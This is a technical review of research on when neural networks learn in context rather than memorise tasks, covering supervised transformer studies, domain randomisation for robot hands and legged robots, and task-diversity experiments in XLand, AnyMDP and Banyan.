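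Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning is inevitably lost as the data grows, unless something constrains the network or its training. Their theory describes an ideal learner with no limit on storage, and they searched for the best model size in each experiment. A fixed network that cannot hold all the topics is one of the constraints they allow for, so their conclusion need not conflict with Gibson and colleagues' second threshold, above which the network never switches.

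Regularisation also helped. In the character experiments, penalising large weights stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the runs lasted, but the network then stored few of the labels. When the penalty was too strong, the fading returned. Penalising only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers also helped, while penalising only the attention layers did not. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' penalty worked only when it was not applied to the weights used to learn from examples.

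The theory also assumes a fixed set of topics. A designer who can create a new task for every sequence avoids the problem, because no stored answer will be useful again. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes training on about 410 million contexts, far too many to memorise, each with its own randomly drawn classes.

### Tasks, prompts and directions

Other models are trained on regression instead of word prediction. Each task is a hidden rule for turning a list of numbers into an answer, and a prompt contains several examples of the rule and a new list whose answer the model must predict. *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression* (Raventos et al., 2023) reports that a transformer trained on few rules predicts as if no others existed, while one trained on enough rules predicts as if any rule from the underlying distribution could occur.

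Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training process exactly for a very simple network. Each task is a list of hidden weights $w$, and the correct answer for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. The network has one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning relevance scores into shares that add up to 1. Leaving out a term that is zero in the ideal solution, its prediction for a query $x_q$ is

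$$\hat y = w^{\top}\,\Sigma\,W x_q$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises the example inputs and $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts. With many examples in $D$ dimensions, $\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix divided by $D$. Setting $W$ to $D$ times the identity then gives the correct answer for every task. General learning consists of finding this one matrix.

In ten dimensions, the network has 110 trainable weights. With 10 training prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose. Ten prompts constrain the weights in at most ten independent directions, so many different weight settings fit all ten answers, and most of them give wrong answers on other prompts. With 100 prompts, the test loss fell steadily.

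Bai and Huang derive the whole course of training, but they use a new task for each prompt, so the number of tasks always equals the number of prompts. When the network fails, the cause could be too few tasks or too little data. Their setup can't represent an agent that plays thousands of trials in ten houses, because that agent has plenty of data but few tasks.

In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) separate the number of prompts from the number of tasks. They draw any number of prompts from a fixed pool of tasks, and calculate the error on pool tasks and on new ones. Each task is a hidden direction, and the answer is a curved function of how far the input extends in that direction. They derive their formulas with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with the results.

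They compared two learners. One, which they call the feature learner, applies attention to the 32 original inputs and has 1,024 attention weights. The other, the kernel learner, first expands the inputs into 559 fixed features and has about 312,000. With 24 tasks in the pool and 1.2 million prompts, the errors were as follows, on a scale where always predicting the average answer gives an error of 1:

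| Learner | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The larger learner was better at the training tasks and much worse at new ones. More data would not have fixed this, because the predicted errors on new tasks barely change with unlimited prompts, at 0.357 for the smaller learner and 0.671 for the larger. Part of the reason is that the training tasks cover at most 24 directions of a 32-dimensional space, so a new task generally has a component that no training task required the learner to detect.

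The number of tasks is only one measure of diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses a different measure for transformers trained on linear functions, and still finds a transition from a specialised solution to one that works outside the training distribution. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity through the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks occupy, and proves that diversity can extend learning to tasks with zero probability in training. Diversity can also speed up training, because the network first learns the structure that tasks share and then learns their distinct parts more quickly. Extra tasks slowed training for Kirsch and colleagues, but their random matrices left little shared structure to learn first.

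### From given examples to collected experience

The thresholds differ by two orders of magnitude even among these small supervised models:

| Work | What it counts | Where general learning begins |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled digit tasks | About 8,192, in some runs about 6,000 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains with ten symbols | About 94 |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Topics, with 32 words and 128-word documents | Well above 70, from their formula |
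| Bai and Huang | Regression prompts in ten dimensions | Between 10 and 100 |

*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports another case, in which a transformer made from transistors tended to memorise with ten classes and to learn in context with 100. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small number of independent tasks is enough for linear attention to learn linear regression in context. None of these numbers applies to an agent. The threshold depends on how hard each task is to memorise, how hard the general method is to learn, how large the network is and how long it trains.

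In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also affects the data it learns from. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, every sequence contains transitions to count, whatever the network predicts, so the counting circuit forms at the same speed for any number of chains. An agent that has begun to memorise takes direct routes, so it gets less practice at looking up what it has passed. A small advantage for memorisation could therefore grow faster than in a supervised model.

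Learning from reward also makes each update noisier, and Kirsch and colleagues found longer plateaus when updates were noisier. Such a plateau might partly explain why ReLIC's success curve stayed flat early in training. One way to test this would be to vary the batch size and the number of arrangements together, which Elawady and colleagues did not do.

The prediction that in-context learning must eventually fade does not fit ReLIC so far. In the topic model, specialisation begins when the network has seen about one word for each probability it has to store. ReLIC's agent searched for each type of object hundreds of times in each arrangement, yet it still improved within a trial in new houses. One search may reveal less about an object's position than one word reveals about a topic, and dropout may have limited memorisation. The agent might also have lost this ability if it had trained for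 longer.

The supervised work suggests several explanations to test in agents, including a race between methods, a limit on storage and a delay caused by too many tasks. To distinguish them, researchers have to train agents on task pools of different sizes, as they have begun to do in generated worlds such as XLand and AnyMDP, and continue training well past the point where adaptation first appears.

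## Randomised physics: OpenAI's robot hand and later locomotion policies

In 2019, robotics researchers proposed limited storage as a cause of adaptation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate the cube. They trained it entirely in simulation, but no simulator exactly reproduces the friction, elasticity and motor delays of a real hand and cube. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics or appearance during training so that the policy does not depend on one version of either.

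Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that a policy with memory would learn to adapt to the physics it encountered if randomisation produced so many training environments that the network "cannot memorize a special-purpose solution per environment due to its finite capacity".

A conventional program computed the solution to the puzzle, and the policy only had to carry out two kinds of move: turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy was a recurrent network with about 13.9 million parameters. Its inputs were the next goal and noisy readings of the fingertips and the cube, but not its reward or any physical property such as friction. An episode ended when the hand dropped the cube, took too long over a move or completed 50 moves. Here, each setting of the physics counts as a task and each trial is a single long episode, so in-context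 learning would appear as quicker or safer moves later in the episode.

### Automatic domain randomisation

Choosing how widely to vary each property had taken the team months of manual tuning in an earlier project. Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) instead adjusts the ranges during training:

1. Each property, such as the cube's size or the hand's friction, starts with a range of zero width at a calibrated value.
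2. In about half of the episodes, the program draws every property at random from its current range.
3. In the other half, it fixes one property at the lower or upper limit of its range, draws the rest at random, and records how many moves the policy completes. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.
4. Once a limit has 240 results, the program averages them. An average of 20 moves or more pushes the limit outwards by one step, and an average of 10 or fewer pulls it back. Anything in between leaves it where it is. The program then discards the results and starts collecting again.

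For the size of the cube, the program adjusts a number $\lambda$ in steps of 0.02, and the width of the cube is

$$57\text{ mm}\times e^{0.15\lambda}$$

Here is how the upper limit might move over five updates, using invented averages but the real thresholds and step size.

| Update | Average moves at the upper limit (invented) | Change | New upper limit of $\lambda$ | Largest cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
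| Start | – | – | 0 | 57.00 mm |
| 1 | 31 | Widen | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| 2 | 24 | Widen | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| 3 | 16 | None | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| 4 | 22 | Widen | 0.06 | 57.52 mm |
| 5 | 9 | Narrow | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |

By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm. Each limit had moved outward by about 50 net steps, which requires at least 12,000 test episodes per limit at these settings.

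Starting with narrow ranges also made training faster. On the simpler task of turning a plain block to a given orientation, policies trained on fixed ranges took longer to learn when those ranges were wider. Kirsch and colleagues' classifiers similarly spent longer on a plateau when they had more tasks.

The best Rubik's Cube policy averaged 26.8 moves over ten attempts on the real hand. In two attempts, it completed the 43 moves needed for a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube.

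### Did the hand adapt?

A policy could cope with varied physics without adapting, for example by always gripping firmly enough for the most slippery cube. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe domain randomisation mainly as a way to stop a policy overfitting to individual simulations and make it robust across all of them.

To look for adaptation, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated episodes in which the policy only had to flip the cube. They averaged flip times only over episodes that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest environments would have dropped out of the later averages and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up. The first flip took roughly 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds. Failures were also most common early in an episode.

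Some of this gain came from the cube's position. Each episode started with the cube in a random position, and after a few flips the hand had a better hold on it. The researchers therefore interfered after the 10th and 30th flips, in three separate experiments:

- **Erasing the memory.** The physics and the cube's position stayed the same, but the next flip took much longer. The delay was smaller than at the start of the episode, and the failure rate stayed close to zero.
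- **Redrawing the physics.** The memory stayed intact. Flips slowed down and then recovered, and failures rose more than they did after erasing the memory.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never quite caught up with its performance in episodes where the joint was broken from the start.

A policy that handles every cube the same way should not need several flips to recover from any of these changes. It might do worse briefly after losing its memory, because its inputs include positions but not speeds, so it would need a moment to infer how the cube was moving. But new physics drawn from the same ranges is no harder on average, so it should not slow such a policy much. The extra failures after the physics was redrawn make sense if OpenAI's policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

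The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the first step, a probe could do little better than guess whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After a few seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy for the cube's mass was only about 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for handling the cube. Another probe predicted which of eight size ranges the cube fell into. Its uncertainty started at 3 bits and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges, so the memory held only a rough estimate of size.

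For the block task, the paper reports the probe's accuracy and the policy's performance on the real hand at several stages of ADR. The typical width below is the geometric mean of the ranges, in units of $\lambda$, calculated from the paper's measure of diversity.

| ADR stage | Typical width of a range | Moves completed on the real hand | Probe accuracy for block size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.41 | 1.4 | 68% |
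| Medium | 0.87 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Large | 1.13 | 13.3 | 79% |
| Extra large | 1.36 | 16.0 | 83% |

Policies trained on wider ranges transferred better and held more information in memory, but they had also trained for longer. The first three rows are snapshots of a single run. In a better-controlled comparison, a policy trained on narrower, hand-chosen ranges for as long as the "large" stage completed only 2.7 moves on the real hand, compared with 13.3 for the "large" policy. Wider ranges therefore seem to have helped transfer, but the researchers did not probe the memory of the policy trained on narrower ranges.

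### Adapting to some properties and tolerating others

A probe can find information that the policy never uses. To check for this, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie with and without randomising 61 physical parameters. For most parameters, probes did equally well on both kinds of policy, so recording what had happened was enough to make those values readable.

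The exception was the forward-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which Siekmann and colleagues had varied most aggressively. The probe's error for this property was about 40% smaller when the policy had trained with randomisation. They concluded that the policy had learned to tolerate differences in joint mass and damping, but that no single way of walking suited the whole range of centres of mass. A policy can thus adapt to one property and merely tolerate variation in another, which may also explain the difference between size and mass in the hand's memory.

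They also trained policies without memory, using about the same number of parameters. With randomised training, these walked for an average of 22.1 seconds across ten simulated settings, while the recurrent policies lasted the full 40 seconds of the test in all ten. On the real robot, all ten recurrent policies trained with randomisation walked for 40 seconds, but only two of the ten trained without it did. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had already reported that policies with memory coped with more variation in a robot arm's physics. Chen, Hu and Jin also stress the importance of memory in their theoretical paper *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021).

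Robustness without adaptation can hurt performance. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that randomising unimportant properties could make a four-legged robot's policy more cautious with little gain in robustness. Randomising a property over a wide range therefore helps teach adaptation only if the best action changes across that range.

### Is finite capacity the cause?

The experiments give good evidence that the robot hand adapted, but they don't show that it did so because the network's capacity was limited. Akkaya and colleagues did not train on small, fixed sets of physics settings, or vary the number of settings together with the size of the network. If limited capacity were the reason, a larger network should need to train on more settings before it could adapt to new ones.

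Another, simpler explanation is that the policy cannot observe friction or motor delay when an episode begins. Like the identifier in the key search, it therefore benefits from using its context even if it has stored a solution for every setting. ADR also draws new values from continuous ranges, so the exact combination almost never repeats, and solutions stored for individual combinations would be of little use even to a network with unlimited capacity.

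Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with just two environments. A controller has to keep a number $x$ near zero by choosing $u$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ a=-1.1$$

If the controller sets $u_t=kx_t$, then $x$ shrinks only when $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. The first environment needs $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second needs it between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single $k$ works in both. But $u_t=-0.21x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous value of $x$, works in both. If $x$ starts at 1 with no earlier value, its size goes 1, 1.1, 1, 0.87, 0.75 in either environment.

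Two environments are enough here to make memory necessary, and storage plays no part. The controller applies the same formula in both, so it never identifies which one it is in. A policy can therefore need its history without learning from it. The hand's gradual recovery after a change of physics is stronger evidence of learning than its recurrent network is.

### Walking in unfamiliar bodies

Later projects varied the robot itself. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) started with 50 legged robots and made the variations harder as the policy improved, much as ADR does, producing up to 10 million bodies in a training run. Its network is designed to take the robot's body into account. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives the policy each robot's masses, joints and structure from a description file. This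 description is like the note on the front door in the key search.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) withheld the description from its policy. The study generated about 100,000 robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joint arrangement, mass distribution, joint limits and motor control. In each training trial, the policy practised for a random length of time, restarting whenever an episode ended, and then had a final episode. Its memory carried over between episodes. The policy used Transformer-XL, which had failed to learn in context in Elawady and colleagues' houses. Here, however, its memory covered up to about 18 seconds, which was long enough to include earlier falls.

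The policy was tested on ten simulated versions of existing robots that were not in the training set. Its score was the distance it covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, was among the hardest.

| Policy | Average for ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
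| Told the robot's body plan, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gain from practice is small on average, partly because LocoFormer can adapt during its first few steps. A harder test doubled the randomisation and measured how long generated robots stayed upright over six seconds. All four body types stayed upright longer after more practice. The recurrent network's low score shows that 100,000 bodies are not enough to produce a good policy with some architectures.

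On real robots, the policy adapted to damage that was not included in its training. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large swings of the thighs. A two-legged configuration without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. These were demonstrations, and the researchers did not report success rates over repeated runs.

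Liu and colleagues argue that diverse training forces a policy to learn general ways of identifying its task and adjusting to it. They do not discuss memorisation, and they did not train on smaller sets of bodies to see when adaptation disappears. The network's activity for four humanoid robots started out similar but separated into distinct clusters within five seconds. Such clusters could come from either recognising a similar training body or estimating the new body's properties. Walking on shortened legs is harder to explain by recognition alone, because no training robot had that shape.

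Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained adaptation directly instead of waiting for reward to produce it. One network learned to walk while receiving the robot's true joint limits and body mass. A second network learned from labelled recordings to estimate those values from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. In simulation, the combination generally did better than a LocoFormer-style policy that went straight from history to action. On a real four-legged robot, they compared it with the same walking network using the standard values for an undamaged robot. Each success rate comes from ten runs:

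| Change to the robot | Standard values | Estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The recordings for the estimating network covered only 36 combinations of joint limit and mass, though the walking network had trained across continuous ranges of both. In simulation, the system also worked with masses that were not in the recordings. The estimating network had its own training signal, like the exploring part in the bus problem, so memorisation in the walking network would not have stopped the estimating network from learning.

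## Generated worlds: XLand, AnyMDP and Banyan

None of these robot projects trained the same policy on small and large sets of tasks to see when adaptation appears. This comparison is easier in artificial worlds, where a program generates the tasks and the experimenter controls their number and how they differ. Researchers have used three such generators to vary the diversity of agents' training tasks: DeepMind's XLand, a three-dimensional world; AnyMDP, which produces abstract decision problems; and Banyan, a grid world where objects combine according to recipes.

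### AdA and the two XLand pools

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA in the second version of XLand. Each task there combines a world, made up of the terrain, the objects and all starting positions, with a game. The game has a goal and a set of production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. AdA sees the goal, but a game can hide some or all of its rules, and AdA has to find the hidden ones by trying things out. A wrong combination can use up an object it needs, which puts the goal out of reach until the next reset.

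Episodes lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and each training trial had one to six of them. AdA used a Transformer-XL as its memory and learned from reward as RL² does, after early guidance from a smaller trained agent. The main version trained for 100 billion steps and then attempted 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, it scored higher with more practice episodes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. A version with an ordinary recurrent network did not adapt.

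To test the effect of the number of tasks, the team made two pools by pairing lists of worlds with lists of games:

| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Tasks the agent trains on (estimate) | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Tasks per world (estimate) | about 320 | about 25 |
| Tasks per game (estimate) | about 25 | about 2.5 |

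The team trained two agents on each pool for 25 billion steps, one with 23 million transformer parameters and one with 75 million. Both sizes scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the large pool, and the difference was greatest at the low end of the scores. Training on the small pool hurt the larger model more, and the team suggested that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. Each result comes from a single training run, because earlier runs had varied little.

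Even 200 million tasks could be too few, and the agent trains on hardly any of them. The training program gives 30 trials to each task it finds neither too easy nor too hard. If episodes average about 190 steps and trials average 3.5 episodes, each task takes about 20,000 steps, so 25 billion steps cover about 1.3 million tasks, less than 1% of the small pool. Even if every task were as short as the rules allow, the agent would get through only 11 million.

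The agent therefore can't have memorised the pool task by task. It could have memorised the worlds and games, since each world in the small pool appears in hundreds of tasks and each game in about 25. An agent that recognises a world can recall its terrain and wander less. If it recognises a game from its goal and objects, it can recall the hidden rules, which is like knowing where the key is and leaves much less reason to experiment. The team enlarged the list of worlds 12.5 times and the list of games 10 times together, so the experiment can't show which increase mattered. The team also didn't test the agents on their training tasks, where memorised rules would have led to high scores in the first episode.

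The estimate also shows why counting combinations overstates diversity. The small pool's 200 million tasks contain only 54,000 distinct parts. Doubling the number of worlds would double the count without adding any new rules, and a pool of 200 million worlds with one game would have the same count. Similarly, the classifiers stored only 1,200 character labels, although their number of possible tasks was far larger than 200 million.

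A pool's size is an even poorer guide to what the agent is practising at any one moment. AdA's main version trained only on tasks from an archive of at most 1,000 at a time. The program filled the archive with tasks where the agent still predicted its reward poorly in the last episode of a trial. Memorised tasks would have had predictable rewards and tended to drop out, which may have limited memorisation. Agents that trained on tasks drawn at random from the 25 billion did far worse.

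### One empty room

In a further experiment, the team kept the goals, rules and objects but set every task in the same empty room. To keep the number of tasks high, it added 5,000 sets of starting positions for the objects. Combined with 50,000 games, these gave 250 million tasks, compared with 200 million in a pool with 4,000 different terrains.

With varied terrain, scores rose with model size up to the largest model tested, which had 75 million transformer parameters. In the empty room, they rose up to 42 million parameters and then fell. The extra starting points had kept the number of tasks high, but larger models did not benefit from them because they changed how far the agent had to walk to an object and not the rules of each game.

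This suggests that variety matters more than the count, but the evidence is weak. Only one empty-room model had more than 42 million parameters (it had 57 million), so the evidence for the decline comes from a single run. The two sets of agents also learned from different teachers and took different tests. The empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations of agents, and the Adaptive Agents Team acknowledged that it could not separate the teacher's effect from that of the terrain.

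Memorised rules don't fully explain the result either. Both pools had 50,000 games, so a large model could have stored the rules equally well in both. Perhaps the larger models overfit to the games in both pools, but in the varied terrain their better navigation made up for the loss. An empty room is easier as well as less varied, but ease alone would make scores level off rather than fall.

### AnyMDP and OmniRL

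A later experiment changed the number of tasks and little else. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a program that generates Markov decision processes, which are abstract decision problems. Each has numbered states and a few numbered actions. One table gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a second gives the rewards. The agent sees only the number of its current state.

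Filling in such tables at random mostly yields trivial tasks, because a few random moves are enough to stumble on the good states. AnyMDP therefore works in stages:

1. It puts the states in a random order from least to most valuable. The agent starts near the bottom, and some states end the episode.
2. It draws random transitions within a band. In a task with 16 states, the agent can climb at most about four places in one step but can fall eight or more, and random actions tend to take it down.
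3. It divides these transitions among the actions, so that each action favours different destinations.
4. It draws rewards that tend to rise with a state's place in the order, and adds random costs for particular actions.
5. It calculates the best policy and discards the task if the top state is worth too little or if the best policy keeps to too few states.

If the agent acts at random, its chance of being in a state then falls exponentially with the state's place in the order. If each state were half as likely as the one before it, the agent would spend 1/512 as much time in the tenth state as in the first.

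Since the states are numbered in random order, state 7 in one task is unrelated to state 7 in another. The first observation doesn't reveal which task the agent is in, so the agent cannot recall the right action from that observation alone. The agent could still learn to identify the task from later observations and then recall a memorised solution.

The agent, OmniRL, does not learn from reward. A program records long stretches of play by several kinds of player, from random to expert. It also has the full tables, so it can calculate the best action $a_t^*$ at every step. The network learns to predict that action from the play so far by minimising

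$$-\sum_t w_t\,\ln p_\theta(a_t^*\mid\text{history up to step }t)$$

where $w_t$ sets how much each step counts. This is supervised learning, and the recordings supply information about the task however little the network has learned. The expert labels never include an action whose only purpose is to find something out, because the program already knows the task. When OmniRL acts for itself, it picks actions at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it tries several while it is unsure.

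The method works well on unfamiliar tasks. In new 16-state tasks, a version trained on 512,000 recordings got 95.3% of the way from random play to the best policy after about 2,000 steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch, got 92.0% of the way after about 297,000 steps.

### From 100 tasks to 128,000

To vary the number of tasks, Wang and colleagues made four training sets of 128,000 recordings each. The recordings came from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 tasks, all with 16 states and five actions. Their measure of in-context learning was the percentage by which the prediction loss fell between the start of a trial and a later step:

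| Training tasks | Recordings per task | Best gain on new tasks | Steps to an 80% gain, training tasks | Steps to an 80% gain, new tasks | Updates at which new tasks went best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,280 | 17.9% | 880 | never | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 38.0% | not reached | never | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | about 13 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | 1 | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 | 80,000 or later |

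A network that starts by guessing among five actions typically gives the best action a probability of about 27% after a gain of 17.9%, and about 78% after a gain of 84.8%. The network trained on 100 tasks gained more than 81% on those tasks, so it had learned to use its context, but almost only to tell those tasks apart.

The last column shows the temporary in-context learning also seen in supervised models. With 10,000 tasks or fewer, performance on new tasks peaked and then declined, while performance on the training tasks kept improving. The first tenfold increase in tasks delayed the peak by a factor of seven, and the second by a factor of five. The 84.4% for 10,000 tasks therefore depends on stopping training at the right time. With 128,000 tasks, the network was still improving when training ended.

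Limited storage probably doesn't explain the jump between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. Recording the best of five actions in each of 16 states takes about 37 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, OmniRL's 43.6 million parameters would provide about 15,700 bits for each of 10,000 tasks. That is ample for the answers and much of the tables the network would need to recognise the task. A race between the two methods, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, is a more plausible explanation.

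Networks trained on more tasks adapted more slowly, which Wang and colleagues call a tax. On training tasks, the network trained on 100 tasks needed 880 steps to reach an 80% gain, while the one trained on 128,000 needed 5,200. Identifying one of 100 known tasks takes only 6.6 bits of information, compared with 37 bits for working out the best action in every state. A test that stopped after 1,000 steps on training tasks would have favoured the 100-task network, which was nearly useless on new tasks. Going from 10,000 training tasks to 128,000 also slowed adaptation to new tasks, from 3,900 steps to 5,100, and barely raised the best gain. The extra tasks mainly protected the network from the later decline.

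### More tasks or a wider range of tasks

All four training sets came from the same generator with the same settings, so the experiment varied the number of tasks but not their range. In another comparison, which bears on range, the same researchers trained a version of OmniRL on Garnet, an older generator of random decision processes that has no goals or traps to end an episode. On new 16-state AnyMDP tasks, this version got only 47.8% of the way to the best policy, half as far as the version trained on AnyMDP. On new Garnet tasks, it reached 99.0%, and the AnyMDP version reached 85.9%. Both versions had learned to adapt, but training on Garnet had prepared the network for a narrower set of problems.

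Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found a similar limit in an open grid-world version of XLand. Their *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers four sets of a million tasks each, with longer chains of production rules in the more diverse sets. They trained an RL² agent on tasks that excluded some types of goal, then tested it on tasks with those goals. It did much worse on these than on its training tasks, even in the simplest set. On the most diverse set, the agent's performance was still far from good after a trillion training steps. The agent used a recurrent network, the design that failed to adapt in XLand itself, so some of its difficulties may come from its memory rather than its tasks.

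Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, directly separated the effect of the number of training environments from the effect of their range. They studied world models, which predict what an agent will observe next but do not choose actions. In one experiment, the models predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pole, with varying gravity, masses and pole length. With about the same amount of data, training on 16 environments from a wide range worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range. Training on 8,000 from the wide range worked much better than either.

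Their second experiment used mazes and varied only the number. Scores are in decibels, and an extra 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error:

| Training mazes | Familiar maze, 1 step | Familiar maze, 10,000 steps | New maze, 1 step | New maze, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.54 | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 16.80 | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |

After 10,000 steps in a new maze, the network trained on 128 mazes made about twice the squared error of the other network, but it had still improved by 4 decibels since its first step. Training on so few mazes had weakened its in-context learning without eliminating it.

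Wang and colleagues also derived error bounds for the two ways of using context. Leaving out a cap on the first term, they are

$$\text{identification:}\ \ \frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal E|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}}+m,\qquad \text{learning:}\ \ \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O||S||A|\,\ln(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the context, $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of training environments and $\alpha$ is a constant. $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the second bound fails. $m$ is the mismatch between the current environment and the most similar training environment. In training, $m$ is close to zero, so the bound for identification is smaller than the bound for learning when there are few training environments and larger when there are many. In a new environment, a longer context does not reduce $m$.

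These formulas indicate the direction of the effect but don't establish the threshold at which it occurs. With 16 states, five actions and $\delta=0.05$, the second bound applies only to contexts longer than about 224,000 steps, whereas OmniRL adapted within a few thousand steps.

Widening the range of training tasks without adding more tasks can also hurt performance on new ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varied the number and range of training tasks across 480 small supervised models. With few tasks spread over a wide range, the models did poorly even on new tasks within that range, probably because the training tasks were too far apart. Models trained on enough tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks only within it. To succeed outside the training range, models needed enough tasks spread over a wide enough range.

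### Banyan and the cost of diversity

Agents like AdA stop training before anyone tests them. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, asked how diversity affects agents whose weights keep changing as their tasks change. Their generator, Banyan, is a small grid in which the agent picks up objects, transforms them and puts them together to make a target object. It varies three things separately:

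- **Layout:** where the walls are. A new layout changes the route and leaves the recipe alone.
- **Task-tree topology:** the shape of the recipe. One recipe might combine two objects and transform the result, and another might transform both objects first.
- **Task-tree instance:** which particular objects fill the places in the recipe.

In Banyan, the agent sees the whole grid and the target object but not the recipe. But combining the same two objects has the same effect in every task, so the agent can store that effect in its weights. Each episode starts with a new draw of the task and an empty memory. Banyan therefore measures how well learning in the weights transfers, and cannot show improvement across the episodes of a trial.

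In the first experiments, the agent trained on one set of tasks for 100 million steps and then on a second set with new layouts, topologies or instances. When the first set had more variety of any kind, the agent's success fell less at the changeover. Only variety of topology also clearly improved its later performance on the first set. Seth and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the agent can reuse one order of steps across layouts and objects but needs a different order for each topology.

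They then trained agents on ten sets in a row, each with $n$ topologies and $n$ layouts. No topology or layout appeared in more than one set. Success at the end of the tenth set was highest at moderate diversity:

| Topologies and layouts per set | Deepest recipes × layouts | Final success on the tenth set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
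| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With $n=16$, the agent's final success rate rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, it was 0.79 on the third set and only 0.81 on the tenth. But over the same ten sets, this high-diversity agent's success rate on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it.

A memorising agent would do well on the tasks it had practised, drop sharply at each change and tend to forget the earlier sets. The agent with $n=256$ instead began each new set about as well as it had finished the last, and got better at old tasks it no longer saw. It had learned what the sets have in common but had trouble learning the details particular to each one. Those details include traps. In each set, about half of the 780 pairs of starting objects end the episode if the agent puts them together when the recipe doesn't call for it.

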